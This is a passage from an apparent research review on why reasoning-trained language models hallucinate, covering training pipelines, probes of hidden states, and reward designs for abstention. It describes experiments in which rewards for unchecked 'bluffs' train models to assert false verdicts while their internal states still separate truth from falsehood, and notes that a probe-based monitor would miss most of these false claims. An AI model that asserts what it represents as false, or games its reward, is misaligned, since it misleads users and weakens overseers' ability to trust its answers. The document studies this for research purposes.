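Newer models show no single trend. OpenAI reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without reference material. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

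Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The argument from ignored knowledge describes this behaviour, but these cases don't show whether a reward for guessing produced it. All of these figures compare one recent model with another, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

### Accuracy by type of training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, proposed that the conflicting results come from different training pipelines. They sorted reasoning models into three groups by how they were trained: imitation of long reasoning traces followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and imitation alone. The table gives accuracy in percent for the comparison model and the reasoning model in nine of their twelve pairs.

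| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero (7B) | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation alone | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
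| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with the full pipeline improved on both tests. DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.7 points on SimpleQA, while MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost 29.9 points on TriviaQA. Each model trained by imitation alone had a lower average over the two tests than its comparison model.

The comparisons differ in more than the training pipeline. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off. The weights are identical, so the gain shows that reasoning helps this model when it answers, not that training made it more factual. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, rather than with the model R1's training started from. They compared the models trained by RL alone or imitation alone with pretrained models prompted with three worked examples.

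Model size also explains part of the pattern. Among the models trained by RL alone, the two small ones lost 20 to 30 points on TriviaQA and the large one lost 5.6. With imitation alone, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 16 points, while the 70-billion one gained 1.1. However, a GLM model with 9 billion parameters improved with the full pipeline.

Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, though they describe the lower scores as hallucination. Their grader could mark an answer as not attempted, but they don't report how often it did. Some of the lost accuracy comes from responses that never reached an answer. Asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation until it ran out of space and gave no answer.

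The researchers had another model check wrong outputs for this kind of repetition. On SimpleQA, it found repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's errors and 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. It also found that the final answer didn't match the reasoning before it in 4.6% and 1.0% of errors, respectively. In one such case, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked to name the founder of a group called the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning, the model settled on Freddie Keppard, the reference answer, and said it wasn't entirely sure, but it then answered "Fred Hager".

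That case resembles ignored knowledge, since the model had written the right name. But under a reward for guessing, the model gains nothing by replacing one name with another, because both are guesses. The two faults together also account for less than a quarter of the errors examined in each model.

A simple form of forgetting doesn't explain the losses well. Yao and colleagues measured how far each model's weights had moved from their pretrained values. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had moved nearly 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B improved, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. Changes as small as DeepMath-Zero's could still disrupt access to stored facts, as fine-tuning did in *MoRFI*.

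### Does the signal disappear?

To measure uncertainty, Yao and colleagues asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each and used the share of responses giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B and rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. For models trained by imitation alone, it rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

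A badly calibrated model can still have a correctness signal, so Yao and colleagues trained probes to test whether the models had lost the information or failed to express it. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of a TriviaQA question to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They refit the probe separately for each model and held out 20% of the questions for testing.

They report that the probes became more accurate after the full pipeline and less accurate after RL alone or imitation alone, and conclude that the incomplete pipelines partly erase the signal. If so, those models would not meet the fourth condition for the argument, and there would be less information for a new reward to use.

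But the published numbers don't support this conclusion. The table sets the probes' reported accuracy beside the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA, in percent.

| Reasoning model | Probe, before → after | Model's own answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
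| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

Nine of the ten probe scores are identical to the model's accuracy. A probe that labeled every answer correct would score close to the model's accuracy but would not match it to the decimal, because the held-out set has about 3,600 questions and a random sample of that size typically differs from the overall percentage by up to 0.8 points. The most likely explanation is that the table repeats the models' accuracy where the probes' results should be.

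The problem is clearest in the row for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. The model answered 84.5% of the questions wrongly, so always predicting "wrong" would be 84.5% accurate. A trained probe with 15.5% accuracy would do far worse than that.

Even correct values for a probe's accuracy would be hard to compare because, unlike the AUROC, they depend on how many of the model's answers are right. The comparison between Qwen3-32B's two modes has another flaw. The hidden state at the end of the question should be the same in both, so only the right-or-wrong labels would differ.

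It is therefore still unknown whether these pipelines erase the signal. Bangera and Gupta's stable probes dealt with errors in the text rather than stored facts, and Laubrock's probes on factual statements became slightly less accurate in OLMo 3 Think.

### False statements in rewarded traces

A reward could also cause hallucination by teaching the model something false. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate this with a trivia question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model places Everest in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, then retracts both claims and answers correctly. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training makes every sentence of the trace more likely, including the false ones.

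They tested this on six open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, training them with GRPO on about 3,600 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. Before GRPO on QuALITY, they trained the models on the 265 books and articles its questions cover. They used GPT-4.1-mini to extract false statements from traces with a correct final answer and to check those statements against the source text or the web. A manual check of 200 TriviaQA statements confirmed that 98% were false.

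They then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three invented alternatives. To measure whether training had strengthened a falsehood *h*, they compared how often the model chose it before and after the update:

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_t, h)$$

Here *M<sub>t</sub>* is the last saved checkpoint before the model wrote *h* in a rewarded trace, *T* is the number of the final checkpoint, and *a* is 1 if a checkpoint chooses the falsehood and 0 otherwise. For example, Qwen3-4B produced one batch of falsehoods between the third and fourth of eight checkpoints in its QuALITY run. The third checkpoint chose them 65.9% of the time and the five later ones chose them 72.0% of the time on average, which gives a score of 6.0 points.

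Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average. As a control, Atmakuru and Goyal collected falsehoods in the same way from questions not used for training, and recall of those rose by only 0.17 points. They also collected falsehoods from traces with a wrong final answer, which GRPO makes less likely. The table gives the average change in percentage points over the six models. In the last two columns, "none of the above" replaces one of the invented alternatives.

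| Source of the falsehoods | Chose falsehood, QuALITY | Chose falsehood, TriviaQA | Chose "none", QuALITY | Chose "none", TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a right answer | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Questions not used in training | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Traces with a wrong answer | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |

The last row is good evidence that the reward itself matters. The models became more likely to reject falsehoods they had written in unsuccessful traces. If writing a falsehood during training were enough to make a model learn it, they should have learned these too.

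The average fall of 7.23 points in choosing "none of the above" is a limited measure of abstention, because a model that picks this option is rejecting the listed answers rather than saying it doesn't know. Still, a model that has come to favor a false answer more strongly would probably also be less likely to decline to answer.

Retracting a false statement gave no protection. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. Retraction is useful in mathematics, where a model can abandon a wrong step and continue from an earlier one. But the training update still reinforces the abandoned sentence, and a later question can prompt the model to recall it without the correction.

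The effect was strongest on hard questions, and GRPO's arithmetic suggests why. It divides each answer's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If *k* of eight sampled answers are right and the reward is 0 or 1, each right answer gets a weight of

$$\frac{1 - k/8}{\sqrt{(k/8)(1-k/8)}} = \sqrt{\frac{8-k}{k}}$$

This is 2.65 when one answer is right and 0.38 when seven are. A lucky success on a question the model rarely answers correctly therefore strongly reinforces the false statements in the same trace. In a sample of successful traces, between 27% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement.

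The falsehoods also lasted, with recall generally holding steady through a second pass over the training data. A penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY scores by only 0.5 points, and another common algorithm, PPO, gave similar results. Accuracy on new questions rose over the two passes, by 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see steady progress.

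### When the reward changes what the model believes

According to the incentive account, a reward for guessing makes a model answer at lower confidence. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, the reward also changed which answer the model preferred. Of the 200 TriviaQA multiple-choice questions they examined, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. On those 39, the model chose the true answer 27 times before the first pass of training and 15 times after it, while its choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The training seems to have weakened correct knowledge here, although 39 questions is a small sample.

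A model changed in this way could hallucinate even when it acts on its own confidence. Suppose each error loses 3 points, so that answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. If training has raised the model's confidence in a falsehood from 70% to 80%, the model should now state it. The penalty works as intended, but the model's estimate is wrong. Penalizing wrong final answers during training would not prevent the problem either, because the final answers in these traces are right.

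It is unclear how much hallucination this explains. The rise of about 5 points is modest, and before the rewarded update the models already chose the falsehoods 61% to 80% of the time on QuALITY and 35% to 48% on TriviaQA, so the reward mostly strengthened existing errors. Choosing a falsehood from a list also differs from generating it unprompted, though the models also assigned higher probability to the false statements after the original question.

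The mechanism also requires traces that contain false claims about the world. Such traces are common when a model trains on factual questions. The mechanism is a less natural explanation for Yao and colleagues' models trained by RL alone, whose developers focused mainly on mathematics and other formal tasks. It can't directly explain the fall in abstention in the distilled Qwen models, because they weren't trained with a reward.

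Atmakuru and Goyal didn't probe hidden states, so the models may have kept some internal sign that the learned statements were false. Refitting probes at the checkpoints before and after the update could test this. If the probes still marked the falsehoods as errors while the model chose them more often, the argument that models ignore what they know would still hold for these cases. If the probes scored them like true statements after the update, the model would have no internal warning left to act on. The second outcome is plausible if hidden states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues, because training has made these statements easier to recall.

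A reward that checks the reasoning as well as the answer might keep the model from learning the falsehoods. Li and Ng built one that compares each sentence with reference texts. When a rewarded answer contains a sentence that contradicts the evidence, their method reverses the update for that sentence, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, where it scored higher than ordinary GRPO throughout training. They didn't test whether the model had learned fewer of its own falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal raise a problem with any such reward. A trace that proposes a false claim and then retracts it is arguably accurate as a whole, and penalising the false sentence might also discourage the exploration that helps models with mathematics.

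## A reward that pays for an unchecked claim

Studies that compare complete training pipelines change too many things at once to isolate the effect of a reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov trained copies of the same model that differed only in their rewards. One verdict earned a fixed reward without proof. The opposite verdict earned a different reward, but only if a program accepted the evidence for it. On questions where the verdict that needed no proof was false, changing only the second reward could make the model nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They then used a probe fitted before the training to test whether the hidden states still separated these questions from those where that verdict was true.

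### The task

The main task uses a simple form of Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. Here is a small problem of this kind, with letters for the statements:

- Facts: A, B.
- Rules: C if A and B; D if C; E if F.
- Goal: D.

D follows, because A and B give C, and C gives D. If we change the second rule to "D if F", D no longer follows, since F isn't a fact and no rule produces it. Bottman and Oblomkov made every underivable problem by changing one statement in a derivable one. The two versions have the same facts, number of rules and length, so a probe can't tell them apart by how long or complicated they look.

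The model has to answer "derivable" or "underivable" and support its answer. It supports "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a closure, a list of everything that follows (here A, B and C). A program can check the closure. The real problems had 20 statements, and their proofs were two or three levels deep. The table shows the reward.

| Answer | Derivable goal | Underivable goal |
|---|---|---|
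| "Derivable", valid proof | 1 | impossible |
| "Derivable", no valid proof | *b* | *b* |
| "Underivable", valid closure | impossible | *r* |
| "Underivable", no valid closure | 0 | 0 |

Calling an underivable goal "derivable" is a bluff, which is always rewarded with *b*. A designer could easily avoid this, because a program can check both kinds of evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the bluff on purpose, to imitate a problem with rewards for judging code. Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a reward based on tests is also given for calling a buggy program "correct" when the tests miss the bug.

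The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 11,700 problems with valid proofs and closures. On problems with two-level proofs, it gave the right verdict for 99% of underivable goals, and 77% of its closures were valid. Bottman and Oblomkov call the first figure honesty and the second *p*. Honesty is based only on the verdict, so a model can score 100% even if its closures are faulty.

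### The threshold under GRPO

On an underivable goal, a bluff earns a reward of *b* for certain, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Training should therefore preserve honest attempts when *pr* > *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov set *b* to 0.6, so with *p* = 0.77 the break-even value of *r* is 0.6/0.77, or about 0.78.

GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so the rule has to hold for that comparison too. Suppose that *k* of *n* answers to one problem are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. The expected group average is [*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*]/*n*. Subtracting it from each payoff gives the expected advantages, which set how strongly the update favours each kind of answer:

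$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

In a group of eight answers with two bluffs and six honest attempts, if *r* is 0.621, an attempt earns 0.478 on average, which gives a bluff an advantage of 0.092 and an attempt an advantage of −0.031. If *r* is 0.831, an attempt earns 0.640 on average, and the advantages become −0.030 for a bluff and 0.010 for an attempt. As long as a group contains both, the mix changes the size of the advantages but not their sign. If all eight answers are bluffs, they all earn 0.6 and every advantage is zero, so a model that has stopped making honest attempts isn't trained to resume them.

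The experiments matched this rule well on problems with two-level proofs. When *r* was 0.621 (*pr*/*b* = 0.80), honesty fell to 0% within 100 training steps. When *r* was 0.831 (*pr*/*b* = 1.07), two runs ended at 94% and 96% honesty. All runs used the same starting model, problems and algorithm, as the argument's fifth condition requires, but the choice was between two verdicts rather than between answering and abstaining.

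Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, including two models that judged Python programs. They defined collapse as honesty at or below 20%, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in that range. The evidence is less clear for code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that one model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% and had recovered only to 39% when training stopped.

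Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation in these runs. They calculate that the division would lower the threshold on their main task to *r* = *b*, or a ratio of 0.77, but they did not train a model with it. So the behaviour a reward favours depends on the algorithm as well as the payoff table.

### Pressure from questions where the claim is true

The rule above covers only underivable goals, but half of the training problems have derivable goals, for which "derivable" is the right answer. Training on those problems makes the model more likely to say "derivable" in general, even when it is false.

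To measure this, let *h* be the probability that the model says "underivable" about a problem. With a group of *n* answers, the expected push towards "underivable" is

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(\text{average pay for "underivable"} - \text{average pay for "derivable"})$$

The factor *h*(1 − *h*) is largest when the model is evenly split between the two verdicts. It is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same verdict, because a unanimous group provides no comparison between them. The difference in reward is *pr* − *b* on an underivable goal and −*c* on a derivable one, where *c* is about 1.

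Let *W*<sub>t</sub> be the sum of *h*(1 − *h*) over the underivable problems and *W*<sub>o</sub> the sum over the derivable ones. Let *s* be the effect of an update from a derivable problem on the verdict for an underivable one, relative to the effect of an update from another underivable problem. Adding the two pushes gives the condition for honesty to rise in the next step:

$$W_t(pr - b) - s\,W_o\,c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{pr}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{s\,W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}$$

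Strictly, *p* here is an average that gives more weight to problems on which the model is still undecided. The derivation also treats each step as small and replaces the effects between individual problems with averages.

Bottman and Oblomkov estimated *s* from the gradients, which show how a change in the weights would alter each verdict. For the model on two-level proofs, *s* was 1.03, so an update moved the verdict by almost the same amount on both kinds of problem. With *W*<sub>o</sub>/*W*<sub>t</sub> at 1.57, κ starts at about 1.03 × 1.57/0.6 = 2.7. Honesty would rise from the first step only at a ratio above 3.7, which is higher than any they used.

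But κ soon falls, because the model becomes almost unanimous on derivable problems and *W*<sub>o</sub> shrinks. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dipped to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%. In the training samples, the recovery began after 29 to 34 steps.

The effect is clearer in one of the code models. At a ratio of 1.25, it labelled only 26% of buggy programs as buggy after ten steps, down from 66%. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the figure rose to 92%, but within 30 steps the model was also labelling every correct program as buggy. Rewarding the "buggy" verdict too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, with both kinds of program in training, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training.

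This complicates the incentive account. A model can learn to assert a false claim even on questions where honesty earns a higher reward, because training rewards the same words on other questions and those updates carry over. The reward on a single question therefore can't predict the error.

### Paying at random

Checking the evidence before giving a reward sets the average reward for each verdict and trains the model to produce better evidence. To separate these two effects, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control they call a lottery. When a goal is underivable, the lottery gives the verdict "underivable" a reward of *r* with a fixed probability of 0.77, whether or not the closure is valid. At the start of training, the average reward is the same as under the checker.

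The table gives each run's final honesty, in percent, on the two-level problems. The runs at 0.95 lasted 160 steps and the others 100.

| *r* | *pr*/*b* | Checked closures | Random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.466 | 0.60 | 0 | – |
| 0.621 | 0.80 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.722 | 0.93 | 76, 35 | 0 |
| 0.737 | 0.95 | 85, 68, 78, 83 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.831 | 1.07 | 94, 96 | 87 |
| 2.329 | 3.00 | 100 | 100 |

At 0.95, just below the threshold, all four models trained with the checker lost much of their honesty and then regained it, while all four trained with random rewards collapsed. The initial reward was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

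At this ratio, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a bluff once more than 0.6/0.737, or 81%, of closures are valid. Under the checker, the share of valid closures rose from 77% to 86% or 87%. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race, because the closures have to improve before bluffs replace the honest attempts. They also checked whether the model had just stopped attempting the harder problems. Towards the end of training, its closures were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and a shift to easier problems accounted for only about one of those points.

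The random reward went to 77.2% of valid closures and 77.3% of invalid ones, so it did not favor better closures. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training with unreliable checkers, whether such training helps depends on the difference between these two rates, which is almost zero here.

Nine matched pairs of runs were below the threshold, including those from a harder version of the task with three-level proofs. Five of the nine models trained with the checker ended at 60% honesty or higher, while all nine trained with random rewards collapsed.

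A model may therefore make fewer false claims because it has become better at the honest alternative, which then earns more reward, rather than because it has learned to use knowledge it was ignoring. On the three-level problems, where *p* was 0.66, three models trained with the same value of *r* ended at 20% to 47% honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained a model with a reward only for valid proofs and closures, which raised *p* to 0.77. Three runs that started from this model and used the original reward ended at 78% to 82% honesty.

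### Abstaining on school mathematics

One of the seven tests used a reward that accounted for abstention, which is closer to the problem of factual hallucination. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K word problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for a wrong answer.

Adding *L* to every payoff leaves GRPO's comparison within a group unchanged. "I don't know" then earns *L* for certain, a right answer earns 1 + *L*, and a wrong one earns 0. The sure payoff now goes to abstaining. Putting *b* = *L* and *r* = 1 + *L* into the threshold gives

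$$\frac{p(1+L)}{L} = 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Kalai and colleagues give this same condition as *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering should be worthwhile on average for penalties up to 2.34. The table shows the result after 100 steps. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the test problems.

| Penalty *L* | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstained after training |
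|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.9, the starting accuracy was too low for answering to increase the expected reward, but the model kept answering because its accuracy rose above 75% within 40 steps. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy rose only to 77% and 80%, and the models almost entirely stopped answering.

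At a penalty of 2.9, the model abstained more often on problems it was likely to get wrong. It abstained on 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. At the highest penalty, however, both models abstained on every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. At the two lower penalties, the models still answered most of the problems on which they had been too unreliable for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining.

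So the reward mostly changed how readily the model answered. The fifth condition requires abstentions to fall mainly on likely errors, and these did not. Bottman and Oblomkov did not probe this model, so a reliable signal could still have been present. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) likewise observed that penalties made models abstain on questions they could still solve. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a similar reward can make a model always choose a safe fallback.

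### The frozen probe after collapse

To find out what the logic models still represented, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the starting model before any reinforcement learning. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the verdict, to predict whether the goal was derivable. They fitted it on 70% of 800 problems, tested it on the rest, and chose layer 27, where it was 99% accurate. They then applied the probe to the trained models without changing its weights or cut-off.

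Ten models that started from the two-level base had collapsed, four trained with the checker and six with random rewards. The table also includes the runs at 0.95 in which the model became honest again. The refit probes are a comparison.

| Training | *pr*/*b* | Honesty, % | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy, % | Refit probe, accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.40 | 0 | 0.916 | 50.8 | 97.5 |
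| Checker | 0.60 | 0 | 0.935 | 52.1 | 97.5 |
| Checker, two runs | 0.80 | 0 | 0.966, 0.976 | 54.2, 64.2 | 97.5, 97.5 |
| Random pay | 0.80 | 0 | 0.959 | 52.1 | 97.9 |
| Random pay | 0.93 | 0 | 0.987 | 69.2 | 97.9 |
| Random pay, four runs | 0.95 | 0–1 | 0.963–0.987 | 56.2–72.5 | 97.5–98.8 |
| Checker, four runs | 0.95 | 68–85 | 0.994–0.999 | 91.2–95.0 | 97.5–98.3 |

The collapsed models labelled nearly all goals derivable, but the frozen probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. At its original cut-off, however, the probe also labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable goals derivable.

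Both results can be true because the collapsed models scored underivable goals above zero, the cut-off for "derivable", but still below derivable goals on average. Underivable goals averaged between −9 and −18 in the models that stayed honest or became honest again. In the collapsed models they averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable goals averaged between +22 and +27.

This study meets the fourth condition more directly than the earlier checkpoint comparisons because it used both frozen and refit probes and covered training that completely changed the model's answers. The old direction remained useful, but a developer who used it as a monitor with the original cut-off would have missed more than half of the false claims in every collapsed model.

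The probe did somewhat worse where the reward favoured bluffing more strongly. Its AUROC was 0.916 in the checker run at a ratio of 0.40 and about 0.97 at 0.80. On the three-level problems, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, six collapsed models had AUROCs of 0.895 to 0.953. The training may therefore have blurred the distinction slightly, at least along the old direction.

### Ignored knowledge or a changed representation

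Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model still represents the truth but no longer outputs it, so they call the behaviour bluffing. Alternatively, the model's representation of the problem may itself have moved towards the false answer.

Some published figures support the first reading. In one collapsed model, the frozen probe was 72.5% accurate. Even if all its errors were on underivable goals, it labelled about 45% of those goals correctly, while the model gave the right verdict on only 1%. One run at a ratio of 0.93 ended at 35% honesty, but by the same calculation the probe labelled roughly 74% of the underivable goals correctly. So on many problems the hidden state was still on the honest side of the old cut-off when the model gave the false verdict.

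The other reading better fits the model trained at a ratio of 0.40. In that model, the probe placed about 98% of the underivable goals on the same side as the derivable ones. The model's answer and this part of its representation had changed together, although a gap remained between the two groups of goals.

It is also unclear whether the probe measures the truth or the answer the model is about to give. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the right verdict on nearly every problem, so the label "derivable" matched both. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this problem with a game in which a model should report a number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with a reward to do this, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means that its ranking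 of true and false was almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

Bottman and Oblomkov's frozen probe didn't reverse, but their models hadn't learned to reverse their answers and gave nearly the same verdict to everything. Two of Jayabahu's models also gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was, and in those models the probes fitted only on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. A high AUROC in a model that gives a constant answer is therefore weak evidence that the probe tracks the truth rather than the model's inclination to give a certain answer.

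The refit probes address part of this problem. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted them to the hidden states of the collapsed models, which gave the same verdict almost every time, whether or not the goal was derivable. The probes were still at least 97.5% accurate. The final verdict alone can't explain that accuracy, but the model's confidence in the verdict could. For example, a collapsed model might give "derivable" a 99.9% probability when the goal is derivable and 95% when it isn't.

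In that case, as in the counterexample Ravulapalli and Chadha constructed, the model's output scores would contain the same information as the probe, and the reward would have moved only the threshold for a verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov measured these scores in the starting models but don't report how well the scores separate the groups after a collapse.

They also did not steer the models, so the probe results don't show whether the verdict depends on the direction the probe found. In Jayabahu's Gemma model, adding the direction from the better truth probe at the tested layers made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful.

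The experiment is stronger evidence that a reward can separate a model's answers from its hidden states than that a better reward can reconnect them. The models that were honest after training had also been honest before it. In one run at 0.95, honesty fell to 6% and then rose to 68%, so a model can recover from a very low point, but this model still made some honest attempts that the checker could reward. No run started from a fully collapsed model and gave it a better reward, and under GRPO such a model might never produce the honest attempts it needs to recover.

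### Small models and truth in the prompt

All the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. The probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model on one synthetic task, read at a single token. Most endpoints of the measured threshold ranges depend on one run, and every code run was a single attempt.

The logic models also gave their verdict before writing the proof or closure. A reasoning model could first work out what follows from the facts and then choose its verdict. This might make honest attempts more reliable, or it might give the model more text to justify the rewarded answer. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

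The truth is also much easier to determine in these problems than for most facts, because the prompt contains everything needed to decide whether D follows, although the model has to combine several rules. A question about an obscure person's birthday contains no such evidence, so a signal that the model's guess is wrong would have to come from some record of what the model does and doesn't know. Repeating the experiment with facts the model must recall, and with a frozen probe for errors in the model's own answers, would test whether that signal also survives.

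## Rewards that pay for admitting uncertainty

Several groups have trained models by rewarding them for declining to answer, or for stating low confidence, when they are unsure. These experiments test the incentive account more directly than probes on finished models do, but a change in behaviour alone can't show whether a model learned to use a signal it already had or developed a new one.

### Unsolvable problems in the training mix

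Song and colleagues trained four models on competition mathematics with PPO. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. In the standard runs every problem had a solution, so this reply never earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the faulty word problems in UMWP before this training and 8% after.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones from SUM and gave "I don't know" a reward of 1 on those. The table compares the standard and mixed runs, in percent.

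| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, UMWP | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
| Declined, SUM | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 1 |
| Declined, SelfAware | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
| Right, GSM8K | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
| Right, AMC 2023 competition | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |

The two instruction-tuned models often learned to decline within about 50 steps, while a pretrained Qwen model of the same size took 100 to 150. Chat training had probably already taught the instruction-tuned models to decline some questions, which would explain why they learned faster. The small mathematics model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. It may have lacked the signal, or it may have written "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

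The two kinds of run differ in both their problems and their reward. A run with the same unanswerable problems but no reward for declining them would isolate the effect of the reward, but Song and colleagues don't report one.

Training on mathematics made a model decline 99% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. This doesn't establish broad transfer, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, and a model that had learned to decline everything outside mathematics would have scored just as well.

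This reward also doesn't pay for admitting ignorance as such. On a sound problem that is too hard for the model, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Declining such a problem can pay only because the model is unsure whether it is sound. Let *u* be the chance that the problem is unanswerable and *s* the chance of solving it if it is sound. Declining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*s*, so declining pays when

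$$s < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and nothing marks a given problem as one of them, declining has a higher expected reward than answering only when *s* is below 11%. If half are unanswerable, declining always has at least as high an expected reward. This may be why accuracy on answerable problems fell as the share of unanswerable ones grew. For the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to about 45% when they made up half.

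### Penalties for wrong answers

When wrong answers are penalized, a model earns more by declining any problem it is likely to get wrong. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) set the reward at 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which of five to seven people always tell the truth and which always lie.

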